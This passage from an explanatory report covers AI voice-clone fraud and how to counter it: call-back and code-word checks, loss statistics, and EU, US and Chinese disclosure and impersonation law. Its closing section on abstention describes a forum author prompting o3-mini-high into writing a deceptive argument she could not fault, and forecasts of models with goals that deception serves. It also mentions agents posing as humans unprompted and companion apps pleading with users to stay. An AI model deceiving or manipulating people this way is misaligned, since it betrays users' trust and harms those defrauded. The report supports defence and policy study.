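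The chairman had heard from two people through two channels, but the fraudsters had chosen both. A call-back from the finance department to the chairman alone would not have helped either, because he was the real chairman and would have confirmed the order. The call has to reach the person who supposedly made the original request, in this case Intesa's chief executive.

Experts disagree about which channels to trust. In TechTarget's *Deepfake era demands proof-based security, not just awareness*, Ira Winkler, a security executive, suggests confirming a transfer by email even when the instruction came by video. That would catch a fraudster who has only a voice clone, but not one who has also broken into the company's email, a common way of committing this fraud. The article also describes a stricter rule requiring confirmation through two pre-approved channels, such as an authentication app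 and the company's messaging platform.

After a near miss, DirecTech, an American technology services company, adopted a call-back rule that requires employees to confirm a caller's identity on a second, recorded internal channel. Hurley reports in *How one telecom company handled phone phishing and a CEO faker* that impostors first emailed the front desk as the chief executive "on the road", asking for $500 in gift cards, and then phoned. The receptionist was ready to buy the cards. The company also blocked the network the calls came from, which the impostors could not change as easily as the number they displayed, and the calls stopped reaching staff. The block did not rely on the next receptionist doubting the caller, but the company could set it up only after someone had recognised the fraud. The impostor may have been a human mimic, so the case shows less about voice clones than about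 pressure over the phone.

### Code words and private questions

A family can agree on a code word and ask for it whenever a relative phones for money. This check is useful against "distress scams", in which fraudsters clone a relative's voice. According to iTnews, these scams cost Americans more than $5 million in 2025. Cloning the voice doesn't give the fraudster the code word, because it isn't in the recordings he copied. The check also needs no equipment and works on a bad line.

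The word is easily stolen or forgotten, however. If the family agreed on it in a chat, anyone who gets into one of their accounts can read it. A fraudster could also phone the daughter first, in her mother's voice, and ask her for it. Once an impostor has heard the word, it no longer protects the family. A daughter who has just crashed her car may forget it, and an impostor can claim to have forgotten it too. The family therefore has to decide in advance what to do when a caller doesn't know the word. If they agree to hang up and call the daughter's own number, forgetting the word delays her by only a minute.

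People can ask a private question without preparing it in advance. ITPro's *Nearly half of CISOs have been hit by AI deepfake voice calls* recounts how a Ferrari executive stopped a fraudster using a clone of another man's voice in 2024 by asking about a book that man had recommended. The question worked because the fraudster did not know the answer. But the executive had to think of asking it, so the check is a cognitive defence unless people ask such questions every time.

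ITPro's *Deepfake voice calls are taking off, here’s what to do* points out that software that converts a voice live lets a fraudster answer each question as it comes, but he still has to know the answer. Stolen data and social media supply many of the answers to common security questions. Ketuman Sardesai of Pindrop, a company that sells voice security, says that asking for a mother's maiden name is now "little more than theater" (Biometric Update's *Deepfake voice fraud dupes Swiss businessman into transferring millions*). Losing private messages is worse. The researchers who built a chatbot from ten years of one man's messages had to ban personal questions to make their game work, but a fraudster with the same archive could search it for the answers. The safest questions are about something recent that nobody wrote down, such as what the two people ate at lunch.

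### A second approver

If two people must approve a payment, the fraudster has to deceive both, but this helps only if the second person has her own evidence. If she asks the first whether the payment is genuine, she learns only that he believes it is. If both were on the same deepfake video call, their agreement is no better evidence than one person's judgement. At Fideuram, extra approvers in the finance department could still have missed the fraud, because the instructions came from the real chairman, who believed what he was telling them.

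Diana Rothfuss of the software company SAS, quoted by TechTarget, describes the principle as "separating authority from authentication". The director's rank gives him the right to order a payment, but it is not evidence that the order came from him. The second approver's job is to get that evidence, in practice by making the call-back herself.

Fraudsters try to keep the second approver out of the transaction. The Arup message called the transaction secret. ITWeb's *How to protect your business and people against impersonation attacks* describes a fraud on the Foschini Group in which an employee dealt with a false chief financial officer on WhatsApp and a false lawyer on the phone, and signed a non-disclosure agreement before the company lost 22 million rand. Someone who has signed such an agreement may feel that asking a colleague would be a breach of trust. A company can prevent this by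 telling staff that no confidentiality agreement stops them from talking to the second approver.

### Limits and delays

A limit on payments to new accounts reduces how much a company can lose to a fraud, even if nobody detects it. Arup's 15 transfers averaged about $1.7 million. If the company had allowed only one payment of that size to new accounts until someone at headquarters confirmed the deal, it would have lost about $1.7 million instead of $25.6 million. The limit has to apply to the total across all new accounts, because the fraudsters would have responded to a limit on each payment by asking for more, smaller payments.

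A delay gives the payer time to have doubts and the bank time to investigate. Since October 2024, UK banks have been allowed to hold a payment they have reason to suspect for up to 72 hours longer than usual. But doubts can take longer than that to arise. The Arup employee kept paying for about a week. Biometric Update reports that a Swiss businessman spent two weeks on the phone with the cloned voice of a business partner and made several transfers before he discovered that he had sent several million francs to fraudsters in Asia. If the clerk only waits, the fraudster can keep calling to reassure her. A delay is much more useful if someone has to do something during it, for example if the second approver has to reach the director.

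Delays and limits also hold up honest payments. A company can reduce this disruption by applying them only to accounts it has never paid before, since most of its payments go to suppliers and staff it already knows.

### Meeting in person

A clerk who knows the director by sight can confirm his identity more reliably by meeting him in person than by any call-back, because a deepfake can't be physically present. Meeting is easy when he works down the corridor but expensive when he is on another continent, so companies can use this check only for their largest payments.

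Meeting in person works much less well with strangers. The FBI received about 725 complaints in 2025 about scams in which couriers collected cash or gold from victims, with losses of $311.8 million, or about $430,000 each. The victims met a real person, but that person was working for the fraudsters. Meeting an online partner would expose a fraudster who had used someone else's photographs, but it would not show whether a man who looks like his photographs is honest.

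Bank staff can also make the check. Under the UK's Banking Protocol, staff who suspect that a customer is being defrauded call the police. The banking trade association UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) describes a case from April 2025. Two customers had paid a roofing company £16,000 and came back to the branch for another £15,000. A member of staff called the police, who found the roofers waiting outside in their van and arrested them. The case did not involve AI, but the customers did not have to recognise the fraud.

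UK Finance credits the scheme with stopping £58.8 million of fraud in 2025, from 12,034 emergency calls. Nobody can know how much of this customers would have lost without it. The scheme also depends on customers visiting a branch, but in the same year victims of payment scams made 79% of their payments through mobile banking and 1% in branches.

### Do people make the check?

Suppose that 30% of convincing calls succeed when a company has no routine. The company then tells staff to call back, they do so 80% of the time, and a call-back exposes the fraud 95% of the time. These figures are guesses, but they show where the remaining risk comes from:

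$$0.30 \times (1 - 0.80 \times 0.95) = 0.072$$

About 7% of calls still succeed. Skipped call-backs account for 6 percentage points (0.30 × 0.20), and call-backs that fail to expose the fraud account for 1.2 (0.30 × 0.80 × 0.05). The table shows how the success rate changes when one of the figures changes.

| Call-backs made | Frauds exposed by a call-back | Calls that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% |
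| 80% | 95% | 7.2% |
| 80% | 100% | 6.0% |
| 95% | 95% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 95% | 15.8% |

Getting people to make an imperfect call-back more often cuts the risk by more than half, while perfecting the call-back barely helps if people still skip it as often as before.

The last row may be the most realistic. The 80% in the formula has to be the call-back rate among employees who would otherwise have paid, and they are probably the least likely to call back. An employee who already doubts the caller has a reason to check, but she might have refused to pay anyway. If 80% of a company's staff called back in a test, but only half of those convinced by the caller did, its real risk would be about 16% rather than 7%.

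Even at 7%, a company that received ten such calls a year would have about a 53% chance of losing money at least once, if the calls were independent. So it still needs a limit on how much one mistake can cost.

The evidence on how people behave under this kind of pressure is indirect. *A Familiar Voice At The Castle Gate* (2026), an article by the American law firm Dickinson Wright, cites a Verizon report in which simulated lures sent by text and phone worked about 40% more often than those sent by email. That suggests people are less guarded on the phone, but it doesn't show how often they follow a call-back rule. The Arup employee and the DirecTech receptionist went along with the request, or nearly did. Such cases are weak evidence of how often employees comply, because a call that an employee routinely checks and refuses seldom makes the news.

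Companies can make the check easier to carry out. Help Net Security's *The latest deepfake numbers give CISOs plenty to worry about* (2026) reports that Gartner, a research firm, advises them to make verification the default for every risky request. If the clerk calls back every time, the clerk doesn't have to decide which callers to check, and the real director has no reason to take offence. Winkler adds that staff must know there are no exceptions, even for senior executives. Payment software can make the call harder to skip by holding the money until the second approver has recorded the call, although an approver in a hurry can still record a call she never made.

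### Which frauds are growing?

Loss figures could show whether such checks work, but they are a poor measure of AI's role in the losses. The FBI recorded $3.05 billion in losses from business email compromise in 2025, about $123,000 per complaint. Only $30.3 million of that, or 1%, came from complaints that mentioned AI, according to PPC Land. The Fideuram fraud alone took more than three times that amount, so one large case can greatly change the AI total from year to year.

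In a Gartner survey of 297 senior security officers, 41% reported at least one incident in the past year that involved a deepfake on an employee's audio call, and 36% reported one on a video call. In a National Cybersecurity Alliance survey of 5,000 adults, which Hurley cites, about 36% said they had received a deepfake call. These surveys count attempts as well as losses, and they rely on people's belief that a call was fake. Listeners often mistake real voices for artificial ones, so some of the reported calls may have been genuine.

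The British figures separate frauds by how the victim came to pay, though they have no category for AI. All of these frauds are authorised push payment fraud, in which someone deceives the victim into sending the money himself.

| Type of fraud, UK | Losses in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Posing as the victim's chief executive or another senior colleague | £5.6 million | −53% |
| Posing as the police or the victim's bank | £55.5 million | −18% |
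| Romance | £39.2 million | +23% |
| Investment | £221.5 million | +40% |
| All authorised payment fraud | £576.4 million | +19% |

Losses to people posing as bosses, police officers and banks fell over this period, even though voice cloning became cheaper and better. UK Finance credits public warnings and checks during payment, including Confirmation of Payee, which compares the name the payer typed with the name on the receiving account. That is plausible, but fraudsters may also have moved to more profitable scams. The figure for false bosses rests on only 197 cases, so one large fraud could change it. Arup alone lost about £20 million, more than three times the British total for this type of fraud.

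Most of these checks can't stop the kinds of fraud that grew. When a fraudster impersonates the clerk's director, she can call the real one, but the victim of an invented investment adviser or girlfriend has no real person to call. The number the victim knows is the fraudster's, he can answer any question about their conversations, and the name on the account may match the one he gave. Romance victims made 9.7 payments on average, so the account was no longer new by the time the sums were large. A bank that examines the pattern of payments, or a friend who asks to meet the girlfriend, has a better chance of noticing the fraud.

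### What refunds achieved

Since October 2024 UK banks have had to refund most victims of these scams, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money each pay half. The rule was also meant to prevent fraud, by giving the receiving bank a reason to close accounts that criminals use.

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the payments regulator, found that monthly losses on the main domestic payment system were about 21% lower in the rule's first year than in 2023, equivalent to £73 million a year. The rule applied to all banks at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. Frontier points out that losses fell most at the banks that previously had the highest fraud rates, where the new incentive was strongest. But banks tend to improve after an unusually bad year anyway, so this is only moderate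 evidence that the rule caused the fall.

This is consistent with the 19% rise in the table because UK Finance counts a fraud when the bank closes the case, while Frontier counts it when the payment happened. Investment scams often go undiscovered for a long time, so many of the cases that banks closed in 2025 began before the rule. For the same reason, Frontier's figures miss recent scams that victims have not yet reported.

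Some fraud probably moved elsewhere. Frontier estimates that losses to international payment scams, which the rule doesn't cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If all of that increase came from fraudsters avoiding the rule, it would offset just over half of the domestic reduction. This comparison is rough because the international and domestic figures use different methods to date frauds. Losses through cryptocurrency exchanges also grew from about £59 million to £153 million, though that growth began before the rule.

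Critics of refunds worry that people who expect their money back will take less care. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that banks returned 88% of the money in eligible claims over 18 months, and it sees no sign that people have become significantly less cautious. It bases this on the share of claims that banks reject for customer carelessness, about 3%. That share depends on the banks as much as on their customers. Frontier found that one firm rejected more than a quarter of claims on this ground, while others never did. Only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey had heard of the refund rule, so most people had little reason to change their behaviour. They could still become less careful if awareness grows.

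The evaluation doesn't separate the effect of payment delays from that of the banks' other measures, such as better monitoring. The rule also wouldn't do much for the clerk's employer, because it covers only individuals, small charities and very small businesses, and a payment of millions would be many times the cap. Victims of the false-boss fraud got back 20% of their losses in 2025, compared with 80% for people deceived by someone posing as a bank or police officer.

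## What can the law require or forbid?

The British refund rule applies to banks once a fraud is under way. Laws can also apply earlier, to the people who build or use an imitation. The most sweeping proposal would make it a crime to imitate a person, even if no one loses money.

### Counterfeit people

In May 2023 Dennett argued in *The Atlantic* that governments should outlaw both making "counterfeit people" and passing them along. Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, which reprints the main passages, quotes him calling counterfeit people "the most dangerous artifacts in human history". He wrote that rulers have always punished counterfeiters of money severely because false money undermines the trust on which society depends.

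The philosopher John Danaher sets out Dennett's argument on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions. People tend to trust anything that behaves like a person. Once imitations are common, nobody can assume that a stranger is human, so trust falls. The companies that control the technology can exploit whatever trust remains. People who can't keep up with checking who is human may stop trying and become passive, but democracy needs active, well-informed citizens. Dennett concludes that anything that threatens freedom and democracy in this way should be illegal.

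The experiments on typed conversation and cloned voices support the first steps of the argument. The step from lost trust to passivity has much less support, since people might instead meet in person more often or rely on sources they already know. Danaher adds that the argument depends on the harmful uses outweighing the helpful ones, such as personal tutoring.

Dennett also suggested how to enforce the ban. Many banknotes carry a pattern of small rings, called the EURion constellation, and photocopiers that detect it will not copy the note. AI output would carry a similar mark, and phones, computers and televisions would warn the user when they detected it. Anyone who disabled the mark would face "horrific penalties". Developers would be strictly liable for misuse, so a victim would not have to prove carelessness or bad intent.

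Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, received Dennett's manuscript the night before he testified to the US Senate. Three years later, he renewed the call in *We URGENTLY need a federal law forbidding AI from impersonating humans*. He had just seen how cheap convincing deepfake video had become and learned that OpenClaw, an AI agent, could phone people and pretend to be human. He wants Congress to forbid presenting machine output as human, stop chatbots from using the first person, and ban deepfakes of living people without their consent, with exemptions for cases such as obvious parody.

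### Objections to a ban

Some critics think Dennett's comparison with counterfeit money is weaker than it looks. Eric Schliesser, in his post *Counterfeit digital persons* (2023), argues that forgery mainly threatened the ruler's power, and that false money sometimes helped trade when coins were scarce. Tim Worstall, a commenter on the post, distinguishes coins made of cheap metal, where whoever accepts them is cheated, from good coins struck outside the royal mint, where the king lost his fee. A voice clone used to ask for money is like the cheap-metal coin, because the person deceived is cheated. Dennett's comparison therefore still holds for fraud, but it fits badly when nobody is deceived.

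#### Honest uses

Imitations of people have many honest uses, whereas a forged banknote good enough to spend has almost none. A film studio may make an actor look younger. Someone who has lost the ability to speak may use a clone of her own earlier voice. Researchers need convincing imitations to find out how often people fall for them. A ban on passing imitations off as real would still allow the first two uses, but Dennett wanted to ban making the imitations as well.

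#### Defining the offence

Marcus's rule against AI using the first person shows how hard such laws are to draft. It would forbid a chatbot from saying "I am an AI system" but allow a cloned voice to cry "Mum, there's been an accident." His broader rule against presenting machine output as human would forbid that call, but read literally, it would also forbid a manager from letting software write an email in her usual style.

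Legislators could limit the crime to people who intend to deceive. Prosecutors would then have to prove intent, but if an AI agent posed as a person without being told to, there may have been no intent to deceive. Strict liability removes the need to prove intent, but it holds a careful developer responsible for misuse that no reasonable precaution would have stopped.

#### Free speech and surveillance

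In the United States, a general ban would probably conflict with the constitutional protection of speech. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court ruled for a man convicted of falsely claiming to hold the Medal of Honor, holding that a statement does not lose protection just because it is a lie. Governments can still punish lies told to take someone's money. In October 2024, a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive election deepfakes, in a case brought by the maker of a Kamala Harris parody. An exemption for "obvious" parody helps, but someone has to decide what is obvious, and a cautious platform may delete anything doubtful.

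Schliesser mainly worries that fear of deception will lead governments to overreact, and that their response will itself damage trust and open networks. A state that took the ban seriously would need a way to tell people from machines everywhere online, which raises the same danger of tracking as proofs of personhood.

Danaher suspects that some of the hostility comes from educated professionals who stand to lose an advantage to AI. That might explain who supports a ban, but it doesn't show that a ban would be wrong, and he accepts that it doesn't answer Dennett's other fears. More importantly for lawmakers, he points out that many AI systems that could threaten people's freedom don't imitate people, so a ban on imitation wouldn't cover them.

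### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act mostly allows imitation but requires disclosure. Article 50 divides this duty between providers, who develop an AI system and put it on the market, and deployers, who use one professionally.

| Who | Duty under Article 50 |
|---|---|
| Provider of a chatbot, voice assistant or AI agent | Design it so that people learn they are dealing with AI, at the latest when the interaction starts |
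| Provider of a generator of images, audio, video or text | Mark the output so that software can detect it as artificial |
| Deployer of a system that reads emotions or sorts people by biometric traits | Tell the people exposed to it |
| Deployer who makes a deepfake | Disclose this in a way people can see or hear |
| Deployer who publishes AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest | Disclose this, unless a human reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it |

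These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, except that generators already on the market got until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, created this exception when it amended the Act shortly before the August date. It also postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, but Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) stresses that it did not change the substance of the disclosure duties. A voluntary code of practice gives companies one way to comply. It generally calls for providers to combine several layers of marking, according to the American law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

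#### Chatbots and agents

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets these duties. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. On a phone call, the system should state at the start that it is AI. A special tone alone is not enough, nor is a line in the terms and conditions or a vague word such as "assistant". One clear notice is usually enough, but companion apps, systems that talk to children and those that give financial or health advice will probably need to repeat it. Any system must disclose that it is AI when a user asks.

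A provider can skip the notice if it is obvious that users are dealing with an AI, but the European Commission limits this exception to cases where an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt. A chatbot open to the public would rarely qualify, because children and older people may use it. Nearly everyone in the British policy experiment recognised an unlabelled chatbot, so many users who see these notices will already know they are talking to an AI.

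The European Commission expects an AI agent to disclose both that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. If the provider can't predict when its agent will deal with people, the agent should identify itself whenever it is reasonably likely to be dealing with a person. This goes beyond plain identity disclosure but doesn't require intent disclosure. Someone negotiating with an agent would learn whom it represents, but not what it has been instructed to get her to accept.

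A person who properly reviews an AI-written message and sends it herself has no duty to disclose that AI wrote it. For example, a woman on a dating site doesn't have to tell a man that her AI assistant drafted the messages she reviews and sends him. If the assistant sends messages by itself, it must identify itself as an AI, but the man can't tell whether she or the assistant is sending them.

#### Deepfakes

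The Act defines deepfakes broadly. As the European Commission reads it, the person shown doesn't have to exist, as long as they plausibly could, and the maker doesn't have to intend to deceive. A company must label a video in which a realistic avatar of its chief executive congratulates the staff. A depiction of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower needs no label, because nobody would think it was real.

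Article 50 also addresses some objections to Dennett. Makers of films, satire and other evidently creative work still have to disclose deepfakes, but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. Systems that researchers build and use only for science are exempt. The guidelines give the example of a talking AI used to test whether people can tell it from a human.

Two other exemptions leave larger gaps. A private person who makes a deepfake for purely personal reasons doesn't have to label it, even if he posts it on social media. The platform that shows it doesn't have to label it either, because it only passes on what others made. The generator's provider still has to mark the file, but the Act doesn't require the platform to check for the mark. The European Commission "strongly" encourages platforms to preserve marks and labels, and other EU law may require more of them.

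#### Fines

A company that breaks Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies the lower figure applies, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million can be fined at most €60,000. National authorities and the EU's AI Office share enforcement, and anyone can complain to them. Because the duties are new, it is not yet clear how strictly these bodies will enforce them.

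### What American law covers

The United States has no general counterpart to Article 50. Instead, several narrower rules cover particular uses.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires | How it is enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's bot law, 2019 | Anyone who uses a bot online to sell something or influence a vote | Not to hide that it is a bot in order to deceive people | The state can sue, but has rarely, if ever, done so |
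| California's companion chatbot law, January 2026 | Operators of companion chatbots | A notice if a reasonable person could take the chatbot for human; a reminder every three hours for users known to be minors; a plan for users who mention suicide | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |
| New York's companion law, November 2025 | Operators of AI companions | A notice at the start and every three hours; a plan for users who mention suicide | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |
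| FCC ruling on AI voices, February 2024 | Callers who use AI voices in robocalls | Consent from the person called | People who get such calls can sue for $500 to $1,500 per call; the FCC can also act |
| FTC impersonation rule, April 2024 | Anyone who poses as a business or government body | Not to do so | Five cases in the first year |

California's bot law comes closest to Dennett's idea, but its conditions make it hard to use. The state has to show that someone deliberately hid the bot's nature to deceive people about the content of a message connected with a sale or an election. The law wouldn't cover fifty bots posing as people in an argument over a new housing estate unless the issue was on a ballot.

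The evidence is weak that the reminders required by the companion laws reduce attachment. The duty to have a plan for users who mention suicide may do more good, because it requires the company to act regardless of what the user believes about the chatbot.

#### Phone calls and false executives

The FCC applied a 1991 law to AI voices. The law already restricted calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice", and the FCC declared that a voice clone counts as artificial. The ruling came less than three weeks after New Hampshire voters received calls that imitated Biden's voice. The FCC later fined Steve Kramer, the consultant behind the calls, $6 million, and Lingo Telecom, which carried them, agreed to pay $1 million. Both penalties were based on caller identification rules that predated the ruling. In 2025, a jury acquitted Kramer of the state's criminal charges.

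The 1991 law mainly protects mobile and home phones, so a call to the clerk's desk phone would probably fall outside the FCC's ruling. The impersonation rule of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, fits her case better because it covers anyone who poses as an officer of a company. It doesn't cover a caller who poses as someone's daughter. The FTC proposed in 2024 to extend the rule to cover impersonation of private individuals, but had not done so by the end of 2025.

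Congress has passed one law aimed at a kind of deepfake, the Take It Down Act of 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-made images. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Neither of two broader bills had passed the House or Senate by the end of 2025. The NO FAKES Act would give people control over digital copies of their voice and appearance, and the GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors. Marcus complains that the federal government is trying to weaken the states' power to regulate AI.

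### What China requires

Chinese law places duties on platforms as well as on the companies that generate content. Labelling rules in force since September 2025 require those companies to add both a visible label and a hidden one in the file's data. Platforms must check for the hidden label and tell users when they find it. If they find none but detect signs of AI generation, they must label the item as suspected AI. These platform duties fill a gap in Article 50, but they rely on detection software, which will label some genuine videos as suspected AI.

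Separate Chinese rules on humanlike interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026. They bind companies that offer the public AI with a simulated personality for emotional interaction. The draft that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 went well beyond disclosure. Companies would have had to remind users that they were talking to AI, prompt them to take a break after two hours, make it easy to leave, and have a human take over when a user spoke of suicide. The draft would also have barred services from imitating the relatives of older users.

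The ban on imitating relatives protects people whom a label would not, such as an older man who talks every evening to a copy of his dead wife and knows it is an AI. But the ban also takes a choice away from him, and some people may find such a copy comforting. The rule on leaving would apply to companion apps that plead with users to stay, whether or not users recognise the pleading as manipulation. Like the EU's duties, these rules are too recent for anyone to know how well regulators enforce them.

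### The fraudster who ignores the label

Disclosure rules work on people who intend to obey them. Someone who clones a finance director's voice to steal money is already committing fraud, which can bring 20 years in prison under US federal law, so a further fine for leaving out a label is unlikely to deter him. The EU's duty to label deepfakes would seem to cover full-time fraudsters, because the European Commission's guidelines treat anyone who regularly earns money from an activity as acting professionally.

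The duty to label deepfakes still has some use against fraudsters, because an authority can act against an unlabelled deepfake of a politician recommending an investment without first proving that the investment is a fraud. This helps to get the advertisement taken down, but it doesn't help to find an advertiser who lives in another country and paid with a stolen card.

Even fraudsters who ignore the law depend on businesses that obey it. They need cloning software, a platform or phone line to reach the victim, and a bank account to receive the money.

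#### Toolmakers

In staff guidance, the FTC warned that the law against deceptive or unfair conduct can apply to anyone who makes or sells a tool "effectively designed to deceive", even if deception is not its only purpose. It told companies to build in safeguards that users can't easily remove, because warning customers against misuse is hardly enough. It suggested that companies also ask whether a product needs to sound human.

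The agency has since dropped one attempt to hold a toolmaker responsible. In 2024 it barred the company Rytr from offering an AI tool that could write fake customer reviews, although Rytr had not posted any itself. In December 2025 it cancelled the order, concluding that its complaint had not shown a breach of the law and that the order burdened AI innovation.

The EU has gone further for one kind of deepfake. According to *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, the AI Act prohibits systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent or that generate child sexual abuse material, starting on 2 December 2026. The ban also covers systems not made for this purpose if they can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. The regulation's justification for limiting free expression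 in this way is that the limit is narrow, since for intimate images it covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people who have not consented.

Lawmakers could write a similar rule for voice clones, but the provider would have to check consent before making the clone, for instance by having the speaker read out a randomly chosen sentence. Software can often recognise a forbidden image from its content, whereas a cloned voice that asks for an invoice to be paid sounds the same whether the request is honest or not. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, tested six voice-cloning services in 2025 and found that four had no technical means of stopping someone from cloning another person's voice.

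How much such a rule would achieve depends on what fraudsters do when a service turns them away. Suppose that 70% of them use commercial services, that consent checks stop 80% of those, and that half of the ones stopped switch to free software. The number of fraudsters with a working voice clone then falls by

$$0.70 \times 0.80 \times 0.50 = 0.28$$

or 28%. If nine in ten switch, it falls by less than 6%. These figures are guesses, but they show that a rule for commercial services loses most of its value once free software is as good and as easy to use.

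#### Platforms, phone companies and banks

A 1996 statute, usually called Section 230, generally shields American platforms from liability for what their users post. In 2025 a federal judge relied on it to strike down a California law that required large platforms to remove or label election deepfakes. Later that year, California passed a less demanding law. From January 2027, large platforms must tell users when a file carries a provenance record and must not knowingly remove that record.

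Phone companies have less protection, as Lingo's settlement shows. The FCC can also remove a company from a register of firms that have filed plans against illegal robocalls, and other American phone companies must then refuse its calls. In August 2025 it removed more than 1,200 companies at once. Removal doesn't depend on anyone recognising a cloned voice, but it also cuts off any honest customers those companies had.

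The law can also make intermediaries pay for losses. American banks generally have to refund customers for transfers they did not authorise, but not for transfers they were tricked into making. Britain's refund rule covers both, and fraud losses fell after it began. In November 2025 EU negotiators agreed to make banks refund customers deceived by someone posing as their bank. Under the agreement, a platform that knew of the fraudulent content and left it up would have to repay the bank.

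Since December 2024, Singapore has made phone companies as well as banks responsible for customers' losses from some kinds of phishing. The bank pays if it neglected its duties, the phone company pays if only it neglected its duties, and the customer bears the loss if neither did. The scheme excludes payments that victims authorised themselves, so it would not cover the clerk's transfer of her employer's money.

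Making a company liable for losses gives it more freedom than detailed rules would to look for a method that works and change it when fraudsters adapt. But liability also gives the company a reason to turn away honest customers who look risky. A bank that must refund every fraud may hold up a legitimate payment to a new supplier or close the account of someone whose income is irregular. Regulators would need to count those cases along with the frauds.

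#### When nobody is upstream

Duties on toolmakers help when an AI agent deceives people on its own initiative. If an agent sold in the EU posed as a human maintainer, its provider could be in breach of Article 50 of the AI Act even if no one intended the deception, because the duty concerns how the provider designed the agent.

Free software is harder to regulate. Article 50 applies to complete AI systems even when developers give them away. But according to the European Commission, it doesn't cover free components that aren't systems in themselves, and it doesn't explicitly apply to the general-purpose models that systems are built on. If a fraudster builds his own voice cloner from such parts, there may be no company with a duty to mark the output, which would leave the fraudster as the only person legally required to mark it.

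## What is the case for cutting off contact with networked AI?

A fraudster who builds his own voice cloner still has to reach his victim. Isolation is meant to block that contact, so that nobody has to recognise an imitation or resist an argument. Its advocates mostly doubt that people can keep doing either.

### Four forms of isolation

| Form | What it means in practice | What it leaves open |
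|---|---|---|
| Abstention | A person stops using AI systems | Fraudsters and campaigns can still contact her |
| Limited contact | She keeps sessions short, uses text only or gives no personal data | Whatever the system can do within those limits |
| Offline decisions | An institution takes certain decisions face to face or on paper | The people deciding may have consulted AI beforehand |
| Isolated systems | An AI system runs behind an air gap, meaning that no network connects its computer to the outside | Its operators still read what it writes |

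These forms protect different people. If the clerk gives up chatbots, the fraudster can still phone her in the director's voice, so a rule that large payments must be decided face to face would help her more. Abstention protects people who choose to talk to AI, such as users of companion apps or people who consult an assistant about everything. Much of the case for abstention comes from online forums about AI safety and rests more on reasoning and anecdotes than on experiments.

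### The bunker

Alice Blair's *Cautions about LLMs in Human Cognitive Loops*, a forum post from about the time of GPT-4.5, names only two perfect remedies. One is to solve alignment, which means making AI systems reliably pursue what people want. The other is to "live in an internet-free bunker" and never let AI influence one's thinking. Her argument runs roughly like this:

1. People who use a language model as an external brain adopt reasoning that they have only skimmed.
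2. Models can already write deceptive arguments that a competent reader can't fault outside her own specialism.
3. Later models will manage this in almost every field, and will be more likely to have goals that deception serves.
4. Every partial safeguard leaves a gap that a capable enough deceiver could use.
5. So only full alignment or full separation gives full protection.

Blair tested the second premise on herself. After some prompting, OpenAI's o3-mini-high wrote a deceptive argument about machine learning, her own field, and she couldn't find the flaw even after a hint about which step contained it. But she didn't know that part of the field well, and the model failed on topics she knew thoroughly. Only one person took the test, and the model was following her instructions. She thought it unlikely that models were secretly deceiving their users then, and her third premise is a forecast.

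Blair kept using language models instead of moving to a bunker because they helped her research, and she called this a bet that she might lose. A commenter objected that all her practical safeguards still involved talking to language models, and said that people can always choose never to talk to one, which doesn't require a bunker. The commenter thought this was an excellent idea but deliberately offered no argument for it.

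Blair replied that anyone so worried should also avoid people who talk to language models, since they might pass on beliefs they got from the models. That would be hard. Suppose that half of all adults use chatbots and that someone regularly talks to 20 people. If their habits are independent, the chance that none of the 20 uses a chatbot is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. Second-hand influence is probably weaker, though, because a friend repeating a chatbot's argument can't produce dozens of claims or adjust them as the chatbot would. The commenter accepted the exposure for a chance to persuade other people to stop.

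#### What abstainers give up

The main objection to abstention is that AI systems are useful. If a person considers only her own interests, abstaining makes sense when

$$p \times L > B$$

where p is the chance in a given year that using AI changes her in some seriously harmful way, L is what that would cost her, and B is what a year's use is worth. If AI is worth $2,000 a year to her and the harm would cost $200,000, she should abstain if p is above 1%. Nobody has measured p, so two people who agree about everything else can reach opposite conclusions.

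The benefits also vary between users. According to Harvard Gazette's *I exist solely for you, remember?* (2025), De Freitas found in an earlier study that about half of Replika's users have romantic relationships with their AI companions. These users would lose much more by abstaining than someone who uses a chatbot to tidy up emails.

Tappin (2026), in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, argues that the harm from flattering chatbots has to be compared with that of whatever they replace, and doubts that the average person would otherwise turn to Reddit or an advice columnist. Likewise, the effect of giving up a chatbot depends on what replaces it. Someone who stops may turn to a friend who tells her she is wrong, or to an online group that flatters her just as much.

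#### When to stop

Blair thought she could use models safely for another couple of months, but expected to become uncomfortable once they reached about the level of GPT-5. One commenter compared her to the frog that says everything is fine until it has boiled. Another asked why she would leave the decision to her future self, since stronger models might already have influenced her by then.

When Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was new, she still thought models were too stupid for meaningful deception, and set herself a reminder to check again in three months. The writer of a later comment in the thread, posted months after GPT-5 came out, felt that Claude Opus 4.5 was the first model that could deceive them in some domains.

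The danger may have come more slowly than Blair expected, or regular users may get used to each new model, and those users are poorly placed to tell which. A user could partly avoid this problem by setting a rule in advance, such as stopping when a published experiment reports a particular result, and asking a friend to hold her to it.

### Time with a skilled talker

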